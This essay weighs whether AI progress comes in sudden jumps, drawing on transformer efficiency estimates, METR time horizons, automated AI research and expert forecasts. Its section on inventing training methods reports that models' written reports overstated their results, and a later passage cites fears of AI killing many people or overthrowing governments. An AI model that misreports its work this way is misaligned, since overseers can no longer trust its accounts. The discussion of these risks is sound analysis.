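Before 2017, the leading language models were mostly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process one token at a time and carry forward a running summary of the text. A transformer uses attention to access any earlier token directly. Researchers had been adding attention to machine-translation systems since 2014, and the transformer's main change was to drop the running summary and rely on attention alone. This let computers process all the tokens in a training text at once, which made much larger models practical.

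Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used a broad measure of performance, the error in predicting Wikipedia and newspaper text, and estimated that older designs needed about 7.2 times as much computation as a transformer to reach the same error, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.3 to 46.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM seems to grow with scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models of both kinds and found the transformers 7.9 times as efficient at reaching a fairly high loss and 29 times as efficient at reaching a lower one. Extending the curves to the amount of computation used to train notable models in 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

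Suppose the avoidable loss falls in proportion to $C^{-a}$ for an LSTM and $C^{-b}$ for a transformer, where $C$ is computation and $b$ is larger than $a$. To match an LSTM trained with computation $C$, a transformer needs less computation by a factor of

$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1-a/b}$$

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year when computation grows 4.1-fold a year. The advantage therefore grows as computation to the power of about 0.35, so ten times as much computation makes it 2.2 times as large.

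Ho and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the computation used to train leading models doubled about every six months. At that rate, a 7.2-fold gain equals 17 months of progress and a 77-fold gain just over three years. Both figures overstate the jump because algorithms were also improving, yet both are still far below 10 years, the smallest jump that AI Impacts counted in its historical study. Ho and colleagues also attribute nearly 80 percent of the improvement between a 2016 LSTM and a 2018 transformer to the newer model's larger size.

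The jump might have been larger if the discovery had come later. With the computation of 2023, Gundlach's curves give a transformer an advantage of about 1,300 times over an LSTM, equal to five years of growth in computing power. Developers gained this advantage gradually as they built larger models. If they had spent those years enlarging LSTMs and found the transformer only in 2023, they would have gained it all at once. This example quantifies the overhang argument and suggests that a component missing today could matter more than the transformer did in 2017.

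The estimate is fragile, however. Gundlach and colleagues trained no model with more than 29 million parameters and, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out, had to extrapolate their curves across about five powers of ten. Developers might also have spent much less on computing power if LSTMs had been the best architecture available.

### One large innovation and many small ones

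Gundlach and colleagues also divided the algorithmic progress of 2012 to 2023 among its sources. Since the gains multiply, they compared the logarithms:

| Source of the gain | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with early transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Balancing parameters and training data better | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other innovations they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

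The second row is Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 correction to Kaplan's scaling law. The third includes changes to normalization, the training procedure and how a network represents word order. Most of these changes gave less than a twofold improvement.

This is good evidence that one component can matter far more than the rest. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress is more "punctuated" than smooth trends suggest, and that future progress may depend on finding new architectures. But the two largest gains both grew as computation increased. A new architecture could therefore look unimpressive in small experiments and prove decisive with more computation, so its developers might not recognize its importance at first.

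The missing-component view also implies that components can be worth much more together than separately. Gundlach's small-scale experiments showed the opposite. Multiplying the gains from each change tested separately predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement, so some of their gains must have overlapped.

Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained a small model on every pairing of seven methods for building and training a model with seven collections of text, all published between 2019 and 2025. At their largest scale, better text made training 12 times as efficient, while better methods made it only 3.7 times as efficient. The sum of the two effects explained 88 percent of the variation in test scores, so neither improvement depended much on the other.

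Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. They think it helped mainly by keeping training stable and affordable as models grew, a benefit that small experiments can't measure. Careful text selection may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text.

Within a single architecture, progress can consist almost entirely of small steps. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 documented improvements since May 2024 have made training 33 times as fast, an average speedup of about 4.4 percent per improvement.

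All these estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess is that better algorithms and data together cut the computation needed for a given ability about tenfold each year, with a plausible range of twofold to fiftyfold. It also notes that abilities had recently improved over a year when training computation grew little, which is hard to explain if most gains come from scaling up a few old ideas.

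### Human feedback, reasoning and memory

In 2022 OpenAI began using human feedback to train the models it offered to customers. People ranked alternative answers, a second network learned to predict their rankings, and OpenAI then trained the language model to give answers that the second network scored highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

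On that narrow measure, human feedback helped more than a hundredfold increase in size. But it mostly trained the model to use its existing knowledge in the way people wanted, and its scores on some standard reading and translation tests fell. This resembles the multiple-choice exams discussed earlier, where learning the answer format suddenly revealed knowledge the model had already built up. Epoch AI thinks human feedback would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

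Step-by-step reasoning had a broader effect. OpenAI's o1, released in full in December 2024, wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering. It learned to do this through reinforcement learning, which rewarded results such as a correct answer to a math problem. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved on difficult science and math questions as much as they would have with ten times the training computation. If training computation doubles every six months, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. The models also needed much more computation for each answer.

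The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, tracks progress by a model's "time horizon." This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The tasks mostly involve software. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for several models, and the last column here follows from them:

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Doubling time since the model above |
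|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the original trend for 2019 to 2025 has the time horizon doubling about every seven months. Starting from GPT-4, that trend predicts 32 minutes for o1, the first reasoning model, which was only about two months ahead of schedule. The larger change came after o1, when the horizon began doubling about twice as fast. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning. It forecasts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly.

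Reasoning is therefore the best recent example of one component that improved many abilities, and it mostly changed the rate of progress. The numbers are rough, though. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the last doubling time in the table could be anywhere from 1.3 to 8 months. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

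The gains were also uneven. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked recent models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A component that made them general would probably have helped more with such tasks.

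Memory is harder to assess. Chatbots such as ChatGPT can store notes about past conversations and retrieve them later, but the notes are added to the text the model reads and don't change its parameters. This makes the system more useful to someone who returns to it often, but not necessarily better at anything new. With continual learning, a system would permanently improve at its work by doing it, as a human employee does. Neither study of algorithmic progress can show how much such additions help, since both cover the period up to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues say that newer software for running AI agents may also bring benefits that grow with scale.

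### The pace of progress in 2026

Newer models allow a more direct check for jumps. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, a record. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The difference is

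$$\frac{174-169}{14} \approx 0.36 \text{ years}$$

or a little over four months of progress. The jump itself is smaller, because the index would have risen anyway in the time between the two models. By November 17, Epoch AI was reporting that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. A 10-year jump would have required a gain of 140 points.

Progress can speed up even when each step is small. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, growing about tenfold each year. Public models have reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

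METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speedup, and attributes about 80 percent of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

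Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single step up at Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. Scores from unreleased models make a lasting increase in the rate more likely. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted so long. If the doubling is real, Anthropic gradually moved about one year ahead of its old trend by the end of the year.

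Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgment. According to Infobae, the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

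Google DeepMind reported a different pattern in October 2026. Its internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of the lab's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the lab credited to more computation and investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now leads the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The two companies may really differ, or their indexes may measure different things.

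Work inside OpenAI falls between these accounts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' unaided success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent, so the agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. Progress was rapid, but the agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, far short of the 27 hours that METR's tasks suggest. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such figures to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening.

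### Research that speeds itself up

If AI systems help to build better AI systems, progress can accelerate without any single large step. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* analyzes this with a standard equation from the economics of growth:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

$A$ is the efficiency of AI software and $E$ is research effort. $\theta$ is a constant, $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort speeds up research, and $\beta$ measures how much harder progress becomes as software improves. $\beta$ plays much the same role as rising recalcitrance in Benthall's model.

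Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, $c$. Software that is twice as efficient then supplies twice as much research effort, so $E = cA$ and

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The result depends on the returns to research effort, $r = \lambda/\beta$. If $r$ is above 1, the growth rate rises as software improves, and the equation predicts infinite efficiency after a finite time. If $r$ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

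Suppose that $\beta$ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. Each later doubling then takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before it:

| Returns to research, $r$ | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 6.8 months | 17 months | 9 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |

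None of these paths contains a jump relative to inputs, because research effort rises along with ability. Shah and colleagues accept this kind of rapid progress as compatible with approximate continuity. Over calendar time, however, the path in the last row would look very sudden near its end.

Epoch AI's best estimate of $r$ is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a value above 1 is quite possible. The estimate comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record both the tests they run and the improvements that result. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software, the central estimates are above 1, but each depends on a single measured growth rate. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a range for $r$ of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and about a 60 percent chance that progress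 would accelerate at first after full automation.

Epoch AI has since identified errors in the earlier estimates, in both directions. The estimates assumed that software improves about threefold a year. If the true rate is closer to tenfold, $r$ should be several times higher. But some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from applying old ideas in larger training runs. If much of past progress came from the transformer's advantage growing with scale, automated researchers with a fixed stock of computers would achieve less than the equation predicts. After weighing both corrections, Epoch AI considers runaway growth less likely but doesn't rule it out.

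The equation also has thinking as its only input to research. Experiments need computing power too, and better software may not reduce that need much. Today's acceleration is also weaker evidence because people still do much of the work and companies keep buying more computers. We therefore can't tell from a doubled pace at one company whether $r$ is above 1.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks supporters of runaway growth have not met the burden of proof. In one of Bostrom's models, as Thorstad recounts it in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad argues that forecasters should give claims of such extreme growth a low prior probability and require correspondingly strong evidence for them.

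Another objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the United States, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014 only because companies put far more money and people into the work as research productivity fell 18-fold. The growth equation already includes this effect through $\beta$. The increasing difficulty prevents runaway growth only if it outweighs the additional research effort, and researchers try to determine whether it does by estimating $r$.

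Thorstad's bottleneck argument is more damaging. Even if automation made nine-tenths of the work instantaneous, the whole job would be only ten times as fast. In AI research, the remaining tenth might be running large experiments, making chips or collecting new data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a data shortage would slow accelerating progress but probably not stop it. METR saw no major bottleneck at Anthropic for the next 12 months, though Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion. Thorstad also points to physical limits, since the smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms wide.

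He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings and weather prediction, and he asks supporters to name a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. METR's time horizons, first published in March 2025, are a reasonable candidate, but they cover a limited range of tasks, and computing power also grew exponentially over the same period.

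Even a real exponential trend may not last. Thorstad notes that world population once seemed to be growing faster than exponentially, and a well-known model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite in 2026. For the same reason, he rejects an argument that the philosopher David Chalmers bases on Alan Turing, whose modest advantage over other people in design ability led to the computer. One example from the start of a field is weak evidence of later returns. METR's finding has a similar weakness because it covers one company over one year.

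These objections are strongest against growth that continues through many powers of ten. They are much weaker against a few years of doubled or tripled progress, which could still take AI systems from uneven to general competence.

### Proofs, and a test of invention

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked with the company's AI, Claude. Understanding AI reported the result in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The maintainers of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the proof the next day. Alpöge, quoted by Mowshowitz, describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

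Nobody had known whether the hypothesis was true, so the proof is new knowledge by any ordinary definition. It refutes the claim that a system built on statistical learning can only recombine what people already know, unless "recombine" also covers most human mathematics. The proof is also hard to reconcile with the third premise of the Bayesian argument. The answer followed from axioms mathematicians had already written down, so the system needed no new observations. Computation turned existing information into something people could use, as *From Entropy to Epiplexity* says it can.

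Someone who believes in a missing component could reply that the proof doesn't meet Deutsch's criterion, because a person chose the problem and supplied part of the strategy. They could also reply that the system was more than a statistical learner, because reinforcement learning had shaped its reasoning and a separate program could check its work. But if those additions supplied the missing component, they did so over several years, during which time horizons and the Epoch index rose without a large jump.

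Mathematical results did arrive abruptly. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post by djbinder from December 2026, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The post also finds no sign that AI mainly looks for counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human ones.

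This is the clearest sudden gain in the recent record. Like the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, it followed gradual improvement. The models had been getting better at long chains of checkable reasoning before they could finish a proof of this kind, but anyone counting only solved problems would have had almost no warning. Several companies' systems contributed over several months, so no single component explains the gain.

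Progress in inventing better AI has been much slower. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to devise a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found and the models had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Their written reports overstated the results. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even with prior knowledge of the method.

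The NanoGPT speedrun gave a similar result. The Decoder reports that METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run on improving a highly optimized record. The best two were GPT-5.5, which made training about 1 percent faster, and Claude Opus 4.8, which made it about 1.5 percent faster. METR estimated that each one-percent gain by human contributors cost roughly $2,500. All six models are older than the ones behind the autumn's proofs, so the results may already be out of date.

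AI systems get clearer feedback on proofs than on new training methods. A proof checker gives a definite answer at little cost, so a system can retry as often as needed. Testing a new training method requires expensive experiments with noisy results, and someone has to judge which small-scale successes will hold at larger scale. The gains at Anthropic are compatible with this weakness, because its researchers mostly use AI as an assistant and remain in control of the work, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

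If today's systems do lack a component, a plausible candidate is judgment of this kind, which people currently supply. A system that acquired it could do research without waiting for people, which is the situation the growth equation describes. The speed of what followed would still depend on $r$ and on how long the experiments took.

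## What researchers expect and how their forecasts have fared

Many prominent AI researchers think current systems lack an essential ability, but fewer expect a sudden jump once someone supplies it. In public, they often don't say whether they expect a jump, or they predict a date for AGI, which is a separate question.

### Who thinks something is missing

LeCun, now at AMI Labs, argued in May 2026 that language models aren't intelligent, because intelligence means solving new problems without prior training, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the Royal Society in October 2025 that language models are "deeply flawed imitators." He compares scaling laws to Moore's law, an observed trend that can stop holding, in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He has since called projections of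 imminent AGI "widely off the mark" in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that the field was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research. He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this a very fundamental problem. All three men think something is missing, but Marcus's and Sutskever's remarks don't show whether finding it would cause a jump.

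In May 2026 Hassabis said that AGI was possible within five years and would be "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed." His forecast is about timing and social effects, so it fits either answer to each question. His colleague Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said that the models' reasoning keeps getting more general, but that they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. The autumn's proofs have since made his claim about breakthroughs out of date, at least in mathematics.

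Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, doubts that anything essential is missing. In the February 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he says he has held the same hypothesis about scaling since 2017. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* summarizes the hypothesis as seven things that matter, including computing power, the amount and quality of data, and length of training. Amodei thinks that what a model picks up within a session could achieve much of what people achieve by learning on the job.

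### Patel on continual learning

One candidate for the missing component is the ability to keep learning from experience. Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, argued in a June 2025 essay that language models are hard to use as employees because they don't improve with practice. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains why this is technically hard to fix. A network stores everything it has learned in the same set of weights, so adjusting them to learn something new can overwrite what it learned before.

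Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a human by 2032. He predicted "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models" once someone solved the problem, because copies doing different jobs could pool what they learned. Such a system might become superintelligent without any further advance in algorithms. But in the same essay he predicted that companies would release a broken early version first, which would give plenty of warning.

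By December 2025, Patel was emphasizing the second prediction. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) argues that solving continual learning won't be a "singular one-and-done achievement." Patel compares it to learning from examples in a prompt, which GPT-3 did impressively in 2020 and developers are still improving. He expected a first version in 2026 and human-level performance another five to ten years later. He also expected rivals to quickly copy whoever went first.

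Patel's two essays are compatible. In June he expected the discontinuity to follow a complete solution, and in December he explained why a complete solution wouldn't arrive all at once. He also shifted from discussing the models' value to discussing the ability itself, and value can jump when a gradually improving ability becomes reliable enough for employers to use.

Patel also expected diminishing returns, since the millionth AI consultant would see little that the others had missed. He suggested that the gains might follow a power law in the number of copies. If errors were proportional to the number of copies raised to the power −0.3, for example, ten times as many copies would about halve the errors, and going from 1,000 copies to a million would cut them to about an eighth. Progress could still be sudden despite diminishing returns, because a company that already had a million copies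 at work when it introduced the method could get most of that gain quickly.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to the June essay with a numerical version of the overhang argument. He estimated that a human brain performs about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations in a lifetime, and that AI training runs would soon use $10^{27}$, over 3,000 times as many. He argued that if a model could learn as much from a given amount of computation as the best humans do, existing hardware would almost immediately produce vastly superhuman AI.

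The gap in efficiency is large. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and reads the equivalent of 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. That is at least 50,000 times as much text, though the comparison leaves out what a child sees and touches. But Greenblatt considers the gap a matter of degree. He thinks models judge their own work less well than people do and learn less from each example, but that both weaknesses are shrinking. If they keep shrinking gradually, developers will use up the overhang gradually too.

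Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 24, 2026) still described basic learning abilities as missing. Patel noted that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't be his video editor.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, nevertheless expects automated AI research to lead to superintelligence by 2030. A year earlier he had found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover the algorithm for AGI. The mathematical results and METR's findings at Anthropic changed his mind. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that models do well, because it has clear scores, such as the loss on unseen text, and rewards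 persistence in trying combinations of known ideas.

One critic objected that most of the work is defining a score that a system can't cheat. Patel suggested several scores that would be hard to cheat, such as how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. But models did poorly in Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method, which suggests that a clear score may not be enough.

Patel now expects automated research to produce about six years' worth of progress in one year, as much as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. That would put AI five years ahead of its old trend. The progress would come from many advances, so it wouldn't be a jump in AI Impacts' sense, and the amount of research would also have grown enormously.

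### The four combinations

The two questions allow four positions:

| | Expects a jump | Expects no jump |
|---|---|---|
| **A component is missing** | Deutsch, Byrnes, Ruthenis | LeCun, Patel since December 2025 |
| **No component is missing** | Nobody clearly | Amodei, Shah |

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, comes closest to expecting a sudden jump. In that scenario, AI research speeds itself up until it produces superintelligence. Patel introduces a debate between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kokotajlo puts the probability that this process will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50 percent, and Erdil puts it at about 20 percent. But in *AI 2027* continual learning arrives gradually, as developers update their models every week and later every day. Kokotajlo therefore expects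 a very fast feedback loop rather than a single large step.

Christiano's recent statements show that someone who believes in gradual progress can still fear a disaster soon. He argued for gradual progress in the debate with Yudkowsky and now sits on OpenAI's board. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him, speaking in a personal capacity, as seeing "a reasonable chance" that AI kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government within six months. According to the article, most people who worry about such disasters still think they are more likely in a few years than in a few months.

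### What the surveys ask

Grace has led a series of surveys of researchers who publish at major AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) describes the 2023 round, which had 2,778 participants. AI Impacts conducted another round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that about 10 percent of the 19,874 people invited replied and the analysis covers 1,580 of the respondents. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

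The best-known question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave this a 50 percent chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in the latest round. In the latest survey, they gave the automation of every occupation a 50 percent chance by 2098. These questions mean nearly the same thing, so a difference of 56 years suggests that many respondents had no settled view. Neither question covers how suddenly machines will reach these abilities.

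A more relevant question concerns the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2023 a majority of respondents thought there was at least an "about even chance" that this argument was broadly correct. Respondents could agree with it without expecting a sudden jump. The question assumes that AI already does the research, and they could still expect smooth progress relative to research effort.

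The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked about the missing component more directly. In its March 2025 survey of 475 researchers, 76 percent considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling current approaches would achieve AGI (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). But a researcher who thinks AI needs ten modest improvements would give the same answer as one who thinks it needs a single breakthrough. The question also didn't cover how fast AI would advance afterward.

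Cybernews, a technology publication, polled 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4 percent thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4 percent thought current methods were enough and 26.2 percent thought they might be. Yet 66 percent thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 19 of these researchers must also have said AGI needed a breakthrough, so a substantial minority seems to expect the breakthrough soon. The poll is small and may not represent the field, and Cybernews didn't ask whether the breakthrough would cause a jump.

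In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts predicted, on average, that 23 percent of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most resembled a "rapid progress" scenario. Readers first took this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, and the institute later corrected its wording. The scenario describes the state of AI in 2030, which could come about gradually or in one jump.

### Scott Alexander's estimate of the wait

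If AI does need a new paradigm, it matters how long the wait might be. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, offered an estimate in May 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted $t$ years will probably last about $t$ more. If the last paradigm arrived $t$ years ago, the chance of another within $x$ years is

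$$P = \frac{x}{t+x}$$

One way to justify the formula is to treat the present as a random moment in the gap between two paradigms. There is then a 25 percent chance that at least three-quarters of the gap has passed, so that the rest will take at most $t/3$ years. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so Alexander gives a 25 percent chance of something equally important within three years. He dates deep learning to 2010, which made it 16 years old and gives a 25 percent chance of an advance of that size within about five years.

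The estimate depends on what counts as a paradigm. Alexander's list of landmarks includes step-by-step reasoning in 2024, and counting from then, the formula gives the same 25 percent chance within eight months. The formula also ignores the lengths of earlier gaps. His list has only two advances since 1967 that are at least as large as the transformer, deep learning and the transformer itself. At a constant rate of two in 59 years, the chance of another in the next three years is about 10 percent. At the rate since 2010, one new advance in 16 years, it is about 17 percent.

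Alexander expects the true wait to be shorter than the formula implies, because there are more researchers than ever and AI will increasingly help them. He accepts that good ideas get harder to find, but thinks growth in the number of researchers has usually canceled this out. That seems reasonable for AI, although he also thinks companies won't risk a new paradigm while scaling still works, which would cause delay. One of his readers on Astral Codex Ten disagreed, arguing that companies in a race have every reason to explore alternatives and that Sutskever's company is presumably doing so.

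The next large paradigm might also lack whatever general intelligence needs. If there is an even chance that it has the right component, the 25 percent falls to 12.5 percent. That figure does not account for whether the component would cause a jump.

Alexander doesn't expect a new paradigm to cause a sudden jump. When scaling stops working, he thinks, companies will try other ideas they already have, and progress will continue from where it left off at about the same rate. But he also argues that a new paradigm won't need the five years that separated the transformer from ChatGPT, because companies already have the computing power. This is a version of the overhang argument, and it makes a jump easier to imagine.

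The same reader also argued that if a system must learn continually from the start of training, developers can't convert an existing language model and would have to start again. The new systems might then lag behind the old ones for a while before overtaking them, as Byrnes expects.

### The record of past forecasts

Researchers' forecasts have sometimes been accurate and sometimes far too cautious. In 2016, Grace surveyed 352 researchers about 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with what had happened about six years later and judged them "just right" overall.

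In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, checked more recent predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they predicted for the next six months took six to 18 months.

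He predicted faster progress than most forecasters did, but still underestimated it. In August 2025 he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, would reach 32 percent by the end of 2026. The best score was about 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Most forecasters expected models to complete three-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026, and they did so in April.

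The largest error concerned new mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. AI solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. When former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted such progress in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy."

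Epoch AI found that forecasts for 2025 alone were more accurate. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. Other forecasts were also fairly close, except on a hacking test, where the forecast was 62 percent and models scored 82 percent. So forecasters did well when they extended a measured trend by about a year, and much worse when they looked further ahead or had no trend to extend. Predicting a jump from a new component is the harder kind of forecast, which is a reason to give little weight to experts who are sure that it will or won't happen.

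Overconfidence is another reason for caution. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers for ranges they were 90 percent sure would contain the right answer. On one question, about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and far apart that at most half could contain the right answer.

Some experts' forecasts have also changed more abruptly than the technology. Voss reports that in January 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034. By November, Mother Jones was quoting him as expecting an intelligence explosion "in 2027 after all." 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that covers AI risk, describes similar swings among other experts during a period when AI improved "gradually but relentlessly."

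Progress that beats forecasts is only weak evidence of jumps. Todd gives two main reasons for his early errors. He was unsure whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often predicted a value halfway between the old and new trends. He also overlooked that a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large on a logarithmic scale as one from 10 to 20. Both mistakes concern how steep a trend is. Many of the missed forecasts share this cause, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence.

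Suppose forecasts would underestimate progress 90 percent of the time if AI were prone to jumps, and 60 percent of the time if it were improving on a faster trend without jumps. The Bayes factor is then 1.5, which raises a 5 percent belief in jumps to about 7 percent. The timing of the gains is more informative, because if there were a jump, a large part of them should appear in a single model.

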